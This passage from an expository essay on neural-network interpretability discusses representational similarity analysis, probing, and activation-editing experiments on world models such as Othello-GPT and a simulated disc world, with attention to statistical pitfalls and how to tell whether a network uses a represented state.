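RSA is still useful. In Lampinen's experiments, the network that did both tasks looked like the easy-task network partly because it did perform the easy task. RSA also fits no weights, so unlike a probe it cannot memorise labels. Dujmović and colleagues recommend it for comparing activity with tables that each express a definite hypothesis, such as "these images differ in brightness". They object to using another complex system as the standard, because nobody knows which features shaped its table.

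The most direct remedy is to choose items on which the hypotheses disagree, as the chilli set does for colour and shape. When the features can't be separated completely, the experimenter can measure a competing explanation and remove its contribution. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, did this for eleven image-processing networks. They wanted to know whether the networks group colours as people do when naming them. Their standard was a model based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can belong partly to several of 86 categories. But colours that look alike also tend to share names, so a network could match the categories merely by reflecting distances in colour space. If n stands for the network's table, c for the categories and d for the colour distances, the correlation that remains after accounting for distance is

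r(n, c | d) = [r(n, c) − r(n, d) · r(c, d)] / √{[1 − r(n, d)²] · [1 − r(c, d)²]}

The corrected score is zero if the network matches the categories exactly as well as its match with the colour distances predicts. On pictures of shaded spheres, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images scored 0.67 before the correction and 0.47 after it. OpenCLIP, which learned from images with captions, fell from 0.44 to −0.03. Someone who saw only its uncorrected score might have concluded that OpenCLIP groups colours as people do. Its corrected score was 0.16 on flat patches of the same colours, so the score also depended on how the colours were presented.

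Statistical tests must also account for the dependence between pairs in a distance table. Eighteen colour words form 153 pairs, but each word appears in 17 of them, so replacing one word changes all 17. A test that treats the pairs as 153 separate observations exaggerates the evidence. Schütt and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over the items instead. The analyst draws 18 words at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, leaves out comparisons of a word with itself, and recalculates the score. The spread of the scores over many draws indicates how much the result would vary with different words. Igali and Shamoi resampled their 330 colour chips in this way.

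If the conclusion is also meant to hold for new people or animals, the analyst has to resample them as well. Schütt and colleagues found that the obvious way of resampling items and subjects together counts the measurement noise three times, and they provide a correction. For models with adjustable parameters, they fit the parameters on some items and subjects and calculate the score on others. Estimating a "noise ceiling", the highest score even a correct model could reach given the noise in the data, also helps.

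### A world model learned by an agent

*Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) applied RSA to an agent that moves at random through an empty room in a simple grid simulation. The agent sees an area of 7 by 7 squares. One part of its network compresses this view into 32 numbers, and another predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the chosen action. Researchers who build agents call such a predictor a world model whether or not it represents the room accurately.

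Fang sampled 500 states and compared the similarity of their 32 numbers with the closeness of the agent's positions, defined as

closeness = 1 / (1 + |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|)

The rank correlation averaged 0.144 over three training runs, compared with 0.029 for untrained networks. The untrained networks are a valuable control because nearby positions often produce similar views, and even random weights would preserve some of that similarity. The difference therefore suggests that training added spatial structure. However, a correlation of 0.144 corresponds to only about 2 per cent of the variance in the ranks, which is weak support for Fang's claim that physical geometry is "the organizing principle" of the representation.

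Fang reports p-values below 10⁻³⁰ from 124,750 pairs, but these pairs come from only 500 states, each of which appears in 499 of them. If the room measures 8 by 8 squares including its walls, as its name in the simulator indicates, it has 36 open squares, and an agent that can face four directions can be in at most 144 different situations. The 500 states must then include many repeats. A bootstrap over distinct situations would estimate the uncertainty more realistically. Fang warns that a significant result in such a large sample does not imply a large effect, but does not address the dependence between pairs. The analysis also lacks a table of similarities between the raw views, whose effect could be removed in the way that Igali and Shamoi removed the effect of colour distance.

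The experiment also doesn't establish that the network's predictions depend on position. Fang changed a training setting so that the network eventually produced the same 32 numbers for every view, and both its predictions and the information about direction deteriorated. But this destroys all information at once, as Fang acknowledges, so the result can't show that losing position information in particular made the predictions worse. In a larger room of 16 by 16 squares, a linear probe recovered almost nothing about the agent's position after the same amount of training.

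## Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

A board game allows a more precise intervention than the one in Fang's experiment. The rules determine the true state after every move, and an experimenter who changes the network's representation of one square can work out exactly how the output should change. The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello.

### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8-by-8 board. Two black and two white discs start on the four central squares, and black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then turn to that colour. A player without a legal move passes. The board starts with 60 empty squares, so a game has at most 60 moves.

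In this example, we describe a single row from the point of view of the player to move and assume that no other line affects the empty square.

| Row | Is the empty square a legal move? |
|---|---|
| empty, yours, yours, mine | Yes, it turns two discs |
| empty, mine, yours, mine | No, the nearest disc is already mine |
| empty, yours, mine, mine | Yes, it turns one disc |

Flipping the nearest disc to my color makes the move illegal, while flipping the next one leaves it legal. If a network uses a representation of this row to predict moves, making the same changes in that representation should have the same effects on its predictions.

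In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, and its activation vectors each contain 512 numbers. Each move is one of 60 "words", such as C4, which names the square where a player puts a disc. The network uses the moves so far to assign each word a probability of coming next. The input doesn't indicate that the squares form a grid, that C4 is next to B4 or that discs have colours.

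The main training set contained 20 million games in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. There was no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. A network trained on championship games did worse, at 5.17 per cent. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

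### Probes for the colour of each disc

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4 per cent, not far below the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the seventh layer, compared with 26.2 per cent on the same layer of an untrained network.

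The 26 per cent error rate for a network with random weights is close to what a probe would get by identifying every occupied square and guessing the colours at random. Occupied squares are easy to identify, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on 47 per cent of squares, and one that found all the occupied squares but guessed their colours would be wrong on half of those, or about 23.5 per cent. Even the best linear probes did hardly better than such guessing. The hidden layer mostly helped with the colours, which are harder to identify because a disc can turn many times during a game.

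The untrained control shows that the larger probe could not work out the board from the moves by itself. It does not rule out that the probe performs a last step of the computation, a possibility that turned out to matter.

### Editing one disc

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe reported a different board. If x is the activation vector for the latest move, p(x) the probe's reading and B′ the desired board, each step of the edit is

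x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

L measures the disagreement between the reading and the desired board B′, which differs from the true board in a single square. Each step moves the activations in the direction that reduces L fastest, and α sets the size of the step.

Editing one layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers again use the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the next layer reversed the edit. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit on each of the last five layers, and later layers no longer reversed it.

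"Emergent World Representations" tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. If the altered board had N legal moves, the paper took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out.

| Altered boards | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
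| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each wrong choice counts as two errors, because an illegal move in the list always displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about six wrong choices per hundred boards. The unreachable boards are the stronger test because no game leads to them, so the network can't have memorised which moves to predict. These results meet the standard for "used", since the output changed in the way the altered board implies.

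The search had access only to a probe trained on boards, not to the legal moves, which eases the worry that such a flexible search finds some unnatural change that happens to produce the right output. The effects were also specific. When Li and colleagues altered each disc in turn and recorded how the probability of the predicted move changed, the discs that made the move legal nearly always had the largest effects.

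### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they used the wrong categories. The network predicts both players' moves, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player to move, whichever colour that player has. Linear probes worked when the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

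| Probe | Highest accuracy in any layer (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer, black/white/empty | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6 |

Always choosing the most common colour for each square at each stage of the game gives 61.8 per cent.

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

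c = t × m

| Player to move | t | Owner of the disc | m | Colour | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Player to move | +1 | Black | +1 |
| Black | +1 | Opponent | −1 | White | −1 |
| White | −1 | Player to move | +1 | White | −1 |
| White | −1 | Opponent | −1 | Black | +1 |

Suppose the activations contain t and m, and a linear probe computes at + bm + d and outputs "black" when the result is positive. For the two black rows, a + b + d and −a − b + d must both be positive. Their sum is 2d, so d must be positive. For the two white rows, a − b + d and −a + b + d must both be negative. Their sum is also 2d, so d would have to be negative too, and no choice of weights can satisfy both conditions.

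A hidden layer removes the difficulty, because

c = |t + m| − 1

and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. The probe used by Li and colleagues may well have performed a step like this, in which case the network's own format was simpler than their result suggested. In the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the researcher chooses the function φ that describes the world. Both descriptions of the board are correct, and once we know whose turn it is, each determines the other. But a researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network hardly represents the board.

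The linear format also makes editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. A single addition per layer is much less likely than a search to produce an unnatural solution, so this result strengthens the original finding.

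The new categories also helped explain how the network builds the board. A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier moves in the list to the current one. In Othello-GPT, some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. A probe applied right after the first layer's attention heads can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

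The activations also indicate which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions largely changed to those for a board on which the disc had not flipped, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. This is some evidence that the network represents changes to the board as well as the board itself, but it can't replay the game by applying one change after another, because it has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves.

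### Boards that a network does not use

The network uses the board, but it may not always need it to work out the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer from which the network's output step would already give the right moves. If the network always worked out the moves from the board, the board should be readable by the time the moves are. From about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often towards the end. It still happened when the probes only had to be right about the discs that make the legal moves legal.

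By then few squares are empty, and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Even so, editing the board after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves, or that it computes a rough answer in early layers and uses the board to refine it in later ones.

A probe can decode the board from a smaller network even if the network does not use it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Probes decoded the board with 90.8 per cent accuracy from the first layer of the eight-layer network, and about as accurately from one-layer networks.

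To test whether the network uses the board it represents, the researchers started from a position with two possible moves. They gave the network the second move, but edited its activations so that the probe decoded the board that the first move would have produced. If the network uses this board, its output should resemble its normal output after the first move. The eight-layer network's output did, mostly when the edits were made to the middle layers and early in the game. A network with four layers and a single attention head gave similar results, but the edit did not have this effect in the one-layer networks.

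The one-layer network is thus a trained counterpart of the dial network's h₂, containing information that a probe can read but that the output does not depend on. Hazineh and colleagues found that even a one-layer network has heads that follow each player's moves separately, which alone would reveal a lot about who owns each disc.

Where the edit was made may explain part of the result. After its last layer, a network only computes a weighted sum for each move. A square is legal if any one of several lines qualifies, and a weighted sum can't check this reliably. If discs 1 and 2 on one line are enough to pass a threshold, and so are discs 3 and 4 on another, then 1 and 3 or 2 and 4 must also be enough. A board that appears only after the last layer is therefore of little use to the network. The eight-layer network fits this explanation, because editing its last two layers had no effect on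 its moves, although the probes were close to their most accurate there.

### Later evidence about the board

The network might also store the board more than once, in which case an edit could change one copy while the network relies on another. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a second copy by training a linear probe for each square, removing the directions it used from the activations, and training a new probe on what was left. The probes' accuracy at reading the board fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent.

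Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has only one representation of the board. The new probe's score of 33 per cent matches what guessing would give if the three answers were equally common. But in Li and colleagues' data, always answering "empty" was right 53 per cent of the time. Either the score weights the three answers equally, or the new probe failed to learn even which answer was most common.

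Another problem is that the test can detect a second copy that the first probe ignored, but not one that it read together with the first copy. In the dial network, the activations are (s, 2s) and the smallest-norm probe has weights (1/5, 2/5), which point in the same direction as the activations. Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), so a new probe would find nothing and we would conclude that there was only one copy, even though h₁ and h₂ each contain the position.

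Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked how the parts of the board relate to each other. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents. Nothing in such a list indicates that "C4 is mine" and "C4 is yours" concern the same square. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each content. It combines them in a score:

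score(square, content) = rᵀ B f

The probe computes the matrix B from the activations with a fixed linear map. Its answer for each square is the content with the highest score. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, this probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary one. Compressing the ordinary probe to about the same size by a standard method reduced its accuracy to 85 per cent, so the reduction in parameters depends on separating squares from contents.

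The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. The numbers of rows and columns between two squares explained 54 per cent of the variance in how similar their vectors were. That figure was 24 per cent when Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the same kinds of board, but replaced the network's activations with an artificial code in which each combination of square and content had a random vector. Some of the grid-like arrangement therefore comes from the probe's design and from regularities in the positions, such as a tendency for neighbouring squares to fill up together, but a good part appears to come from the network.

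Edits based on this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several discs at once. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself combines separate vectors for squares and colours. The edits change the combined activations, and a network that stored 192 unrelated facts could respond the same way.

Othello-GPT is only one type of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on more than 20 million random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary language did not reliably help and often worsened the results.

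Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then measured how similar the two sets were. On random games the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. I don't think it is, because the scores compare the models with each other rather than with the true board. As in the RSA experiments with added pixels, the similarity could have an uninteresting cause, such as the number of moves played.

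The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games. With that much random data, they still had error rates of 24 to 38 per cent, so their activations can be highly similar long before their predictions are reliable. In the examples shown, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board, which is a more direct sign of spatial structure. None of these measures shows that the models use the board.

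### Detecting illegal moves

The experiments so far mostly concern the state of the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied the rules by examining what happens in Othello-GPT when a move breaks them. They distinguished moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the other player.

The researchers first had the network generate 1,000 games, drawing each move according to its own probabilities. Of these games, 885 contained no illegal move, which implies roughly one illegal move in 500. This error rate is much higher than the 0.01 per cent for top choices, because even a small probability on illegal moves adds up over a whole game.

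To train a probe to detect illegal moves, Cao and colleagues took real games up to some point and added either the move actually played or an illegal one, so the two cases differed only in the last move. They scored detection by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

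| Method | AUROC, illegal against legal moves |
|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on labelled moves | 0.94 |
| Size of the change in activations, without labels | 0.68 |
| The same, on features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.75 |

The second method measures the distance between the activations for successive moves:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

The test corrects for the stage of the game, then compares the four distances from the suspect move onwards with the four before it. Unusually short distances count as a sign of an illegal move. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The score of 0.75 comes from the best of eight versions.

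A second linear probe, which also had to identify which rule the move had broken, was right 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to detect, even though the list of moves is enough to identify most of them.

The probe result suggests that the activations after a move contain much information about whether it was legal. But the training games contained no illegal moves, so part of what the probe detects could be the network's reaction to unfamiliar input. This explanation is incomplete, because the second probe could often distinguish between the violations. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work, and suggest pushing the activations towards each kind of illegal move. Until someone does this, the evidence that the network uses the rules comes from the board edits, where it has to find the legal moves on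 a board it did not compute itself.

### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, researchers who examined individual neurons of Othello-GPT proposed that the network has learned a "bag of heuristics", a large number of local rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh and colleagues quote one of the rules, which belongs to a single neuron in an early layer:

if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs"

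This is usually a good guess. The player who took A4 has probably trapped B4 and C4 between A4 and D4, which always has a disc on it because it is one of the central squares. But the move may have been legal because of a different line, and B4, C4 and D4 could all still belong to the opponent. The rule would then give the wrong answer, and other parts of the network would have to correct it.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it turned. This is an encoding model that uses a tree instead of a weighted sum. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule detects a particular line of discs that makes a particular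 square a legal move.

An encoding model can fit well without describing what a neuron does, as the brightness-tuned transistors showed, so Singh and colleagues also intervened on the network. For each square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, such as a row and a diagonal, and switched off the neurons that their trees assigned to one of them. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when the targeted line made it legal, and by 0.031 when the other line did. The contrast was sharper for the 48 squares outside the centre, where the probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases when the targeted line made the move legal, and in 0.76 per cent when the other line did. The neurons therefore contribute to the computation that the trees describe, but since most moves survived, other parts of the network must contribute as well.

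Othello-GPT still meets the definition of a world model used here, which requires only that the network use a representation of the board, however it computes it. The editing experiments show that there is such a representation between the list of moves and the predictions. If the network instead had rules leading straight from past moves to legal moves, changing one disc in the network's activations would not produce the right moves for the new board. Some people expect a world model to be a compact procedure, like a short program that places each disc and turns the trapped ones. Othello-GPT does not seem to work that way, and with eight layers it could not run such a program move by move.

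Local rules also suit the second half of the task, because a square is legal if at least one line from it qualifies. Having each neuron in a set check one line is a reasonable way to compute this, and a programmer might write the check similarly.

The objection is stronger against the claim that the model is faithful. A person learns the rule for trapping discs once and can apply it anywhere on the board, but a network with separate rules for separate places has to learn each one from examples, so it could be right in one corner and wrong in another. The experiment without C5 openings does not rule this out. It removed a quarter of the possible games, but nearly every short line of discs presumably still occurred in the rest, so a network using only local rules would also have passed the test.

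The unreachable boards are better evidence, because a network with unreliable local rules should make more mistakes on them, and Othello-GPT did not. But each differed in only one square from a board the network had computed from a legal game, so most of its local patterns would have been familiar. A harder test would leave a pattern out of training in one part of the board while keeping it elsewhere, and check whether the network handles it correctly where it was left out. Researchers can also change the rules of the game, or retrain the network on a related task and see what carries over.

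## Othello with changed rules and a world of moving discs

Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but experiments on one game cannot explain why it learned to. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on three simplified versions of Othello and on a simulated world of moving discs. All the networks are the same size as Othello-GPT, and only the input and output layers differ between the two worlds. They applied the same probes and edits to every network, so differences in the results should mostly come from the environment.

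### Three simpler games

In standard Othello, a move has to trap opposing discs, which then flip to the player's colour. The variants change where players may put a disc, whether trapped discs flip, or both.

With adjacent placement, players may put a disc next to any of their own, including diagonally. If trapped discs still flip, only 0.27 discs flip per move, compared with 2.2 in the standard game. Without flipping, discs never change colour.

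If players follow the standard placement rule but never flip discs, each square ends up with the same colour in every game. The four starting discs form a checkerboard, so a line can trap only one disc, and each new disc lands two squares from one of the player's own, which continues the pattern.

### The disc world

In the disc world, called Rayworld, two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat, trapezoidal area. An observer at one end casts 128 rays into it. Each ray returns 0.4 or 0.8, depending on which disc it hits first, or 0 if it hits neither. The network receives one row of 128 numbers per frame and predicts the next row. It never receives a disc's distance, but a nearer disc covers more rays and can hide the other. The world state consists of eight numbers that give the position and velocity of both discs.

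Every network closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between a guess that ignores the history and the best possible prediction, so a failure to learn the task can't explain why an edit failed.

### Editing with probes and with an encoding model

Brodjian and colleagues flipped one disc after 20 moves in Othello, and moved one disc to a random place in Rayworld. They then tried to write the new state s* into the activations h. Their first method uses a linear probe with the reading ŝ = Wh + b:

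h* = h + αW⁺(s* − ŝ)

W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, turns a desired change in the probe's reading into the smallest change in the activations that produces it. With α = 1, the probe's reading is exactly s* afterwards. The second method follows the gradient of a probe with one hidden layer, as in the original Othello experiments.

The third method, the "inverse map", is an encoding model g that predicts activations from the world state. Instead of only scoring the predictions, Brodjian and colleagues write them into the network:

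h* = g(s*)

This replaces the whole activation vector at one layer. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) recommends encoding models for studying language models too, on the grounds that they help answer different questions from ordinary probes. Using an encoding model to edit a network goes beyond that recommendation.

Two scores measure the result. The edit index considers only the parts of the output that should change. If E_new is the prediction's error relative to the correct output after the edit, and E_old its error relative to the correct output without the edit, then

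edit index = (E_old − E_new) / (E_old + E_new)

It runs from −1, when the prediction still matches the old world, to +1, when it matches the new one. Edit fidelity covers the whole output:

edit fidelity = 1 − (error with the edit) / (error without the edit)

Here both errors are relative to the new world. A fidelity of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than making no edit.

Suppose one ray should change from 0 to 0.8. The network predicts 0 before the edit and 0.6 after it, so E_new is 0.2, E_old is 0.6 and the index is +0.5. If all other rays are right, the fidelity is 0.75. If the edit also wrongly raises another ray to 0.8, the index is still +0.5 but the fidelity drops to −0.03. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

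### Good probes and failed edits

In the table, probe skill is the fraction by which a linear probe reduces error compared with a simple guess. The guess is the most common content of each square in Othello and the average state in Rayworld.

| Environment | Probe skill, network | Probe skill, raw input | Edit index, better of the two probe methods | Edit index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
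| Standard Othello | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.947 | 0.888 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Standard Rayworld | 0.872 | 0.305 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

Probes read the board slightly more accurately from the network for adjacent placement without flipping than from the one for standard Othello, but only the standard network responds properly to edits. The scores on raw input explain part of this. Without flipping, a disc belongs to whoever placed it, so a linear probe can read the board as well from the list of moves as from the network. This board is therefore not "learned" in the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use.

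The network must use the colours in some form, even though the edits failed, because legal moves in this variant depend on them and it predicts almost perfectly. Flipping a single disc creates a board that no game can reach, because the number of moves fixes how many discs each player has. When Brodjian and colleagues instead flipped two discs of opposite colours, the inverse map reached +0.88 on boards that a game could reach.

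Unreachable boards also explain only part of the problem. An inverse map fitted only to activations after move 20 edited single discs with an index of +0.86. It also worked after nearby even-numbered moves, but failed after odd-numbered ones, when the other player moves next. The network therefore seems to represent colours differently depending on whose turn it is, and neither kind of probe provided a way to edit that representation. Although a successful edit is evidence that a network uses a representation, an edit may fail only because the experimenter made it the wrong way.

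In the checkerboard game, the network may have no separate representation of colour to edit. The square already determines the disc's colour, so the network doesn't need one, and its training games contain no evidence of what a disc of the wrong colour would do.

### Why probe weights are a poor guide for edits

One possible reason for the failures in Rayworld is that a probe's weights need not match the way the network encodes a variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with an example like the pair of voxels described earlier, where x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. The best decoder has the weights w = (1, −1), but the signal's pattern, the change in the measurements when s rises by 1, is (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues show how to recover the pattern a from the weights of a linear decoder:

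a = Cov(x)w / Var(ŝ)

Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the measurements and ŝ is the decoder's reading. If s and n are independent, Cov(x)w equals (Var(s), 0). Dividing by Var(ŝ), which here equals Var(s), gives (1, 0).

The difference matters for edits. To raise the decoder's reading by 1, the pseudoinverse adds (1/2, −1/2) to the measurements, which has the same effect as raising s by 1 and lowering n by 1/2. In a network, n could be another variable that affects the output, and the edit would change that variable too. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises s by 1 without changing n.

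Patterns can also be more stable than weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each probe five times on different parts of the data and measured the cosine similarity of the least similar pair, where 1 means identical directions. The median was 0.82 for weights in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for patterns in both models.

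Brodjian and colleagues therefore tried to edit Rayworld along encoding directions, which they found by measuring how average activations change with each state variable. This failed as well. The best result had an edit index of −0.02 and a fidelity of 0.02, so the difference between weights and patterns is not the whole explanation.

### Checking what an edit changed

An edit can also fail because it changes the target too little or everything else too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) measure both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* Their test sentences resemble "the boy with the keys opens the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They edit a language model's activations to make the subject plural, then apply new probes trained on separate data.

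Completeness, C, measures how fully these probes now indicate a plural subject. Selectivity, S, measures how little their reading of the other noun has changed (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for something else). The overall score is

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is zero.

With every method, stronger edits were more complete but less selective. In the final layer of GPT-2 and three Pythia models, edits that followed the gradient of a nonlinear probe had a reliability between 0.92 and 0.98, while linear edits ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. BERT was the exception, with 0.84 for the best linear method and at most 0.55 for the nonlinear ones. Canby and colleagues also found that more complete edits affected the choice of verb more. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores and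 reports that a method without a probe often does better still.

These checks help explain a failed edit, because an incomplete edit gives little evidence about whether the network uses the property. But an edit can produce the intended probe reading and still have no effect on the output. In Rayworld, the linear probe's reading matched the new position exactly after an edit with α = 1, yet the disc in the predicted frame did not move.

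### A disc that moves only on the probe

A toy world with five rays shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations are a picture of the next frame, so a disc at position 2 gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and a disc at position 4 gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). A linear probe with weights (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and the constant 3 reads every position correctly. If all positions are equally common, the encoding direction is (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2), the same direction the pseudoinverse gives.

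To move the disc from position 2 to position 4, we add twice this direction:

(0, 1, 0, 0, 0) + (−0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4) = (−0.4, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.4)

The probe now reads 4, but the picture still shows the disc mainly at position 2. The edit index is −0.6. No single direction could work for every move, because a move from 2 to 4 changes different rays than a move from 1 to 3. An inverse map avoids this problem because it learns that position 4 goes with (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and writes those values.

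A probe that treats the positions as five categories would also work, because it has a separate direction for each category. Brodjian and colleagues found something similar in a version of Rayworld with eight rays and larger discs. Gradient edits had an index of −0.07 when the probe predicted continuous positions, and between +0.35 and +0.39 when it predicted which cell of an evenly spaced grid contained each disc. The index rose to +0.59 when each category grouped the positions that light the same rays. Rounding the positions to the centres of these groups, but still predicting them as numbers, gave only −0.05, so the improvement came from using categories and not just from lower precision.

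Another version dimmed each disc gradually towards its edge, so that small movements changed the brightness of every ray the disc covered. Training clearly made position easier to read, raising the linear probe's skill from 0.62 on an untrained network to 0.96, but the better of the two probe-based edits still had an index of −0.09. Comparing probes on trained and untrained networks would therefore have given a misleading impression of how the network makes its predictions.

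### What the inverse map writes

In standard Rayworld, the inverse map explains only 34 per cent of the variance in the activations at the layer where its edits work best. Those edits can still succeed because much of the remaining variance seems to matter little for the next frame. As in Lampinen's experiments with easy and hard features, the share of variance that a variable explains is a poor guide to its importance.

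The map does more than retrieve training examples. Writing the average activations for the ten most similar training states into the network gave an index of +0.33, compared with +0.59 for the map.

The inverse map's success doesn't show that the network represents the discs' coordinates. If an encoding model predicted the last layer's activations perfectly, replacing the real activations with the predicted ones would produce the right output in any network that predicts well, however it works. Brodjian and colleagues therefore passed each layer's activations directly to the output layer to see what they contain. A rough picture of the next frame appears after the third layer, and most of the frame appears after the fifth. The inverse map starts to work at about the same depth, so it probably writes a partly drawn frame into the activations.

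Replacing the last three frames of the input with frames from the edited world, without editing the activations, gave an index of +0.63. Replacing only the last frame gave −0.09. These results fit Brodjian and colleagues' proposed explanation that the network shifts the pattern of recent frames and then refines it, without computing where the discs are on the plane.

In standard Othello, by contrast, the inverse map works only after the fourth and fifth layers. When Brodjian and colleagues stopped the last two layers from looking back at earlier moves, the network's predictions hardly got worse, but doing the same from the fifth layer onwards made them clearly worse. The network apparently assembles the board from the moves by about the fifth layer, then uses it to work out the legal moves. Writing in a board earlier fails because the following layers are still assembling one, and writing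 it in later fails because it lacks details that the network has since added.

### When a network needs the world state

Brodjian and colleagues explain the contrast with causal states, an idea from Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001). A predictor can treat two histories x and x′ as the same if they make everything that follows equally likely:

x ~ x′ when P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

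Each group of equivalent histories is one causal state. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) explains that causal states are the smallest summary of the history sufficient for prediction. Once we know the causal state, the rest of the history doesn't improve the prediction, and any other sufficient summary preserves at least the same distinctions between histories.

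The dial moves forward one position every second. A network receives the starting position and must predict each second whether the current position is even or odd. Starting at 0 or at 2 leads to the same sequence of answers, so there are only two causal states, even though the input includes the starting position. If someone may later ask for the exact position, those two starts lead to different answers to that question, and there are four causal states. Adding possible questions can split causal states but never merge them.

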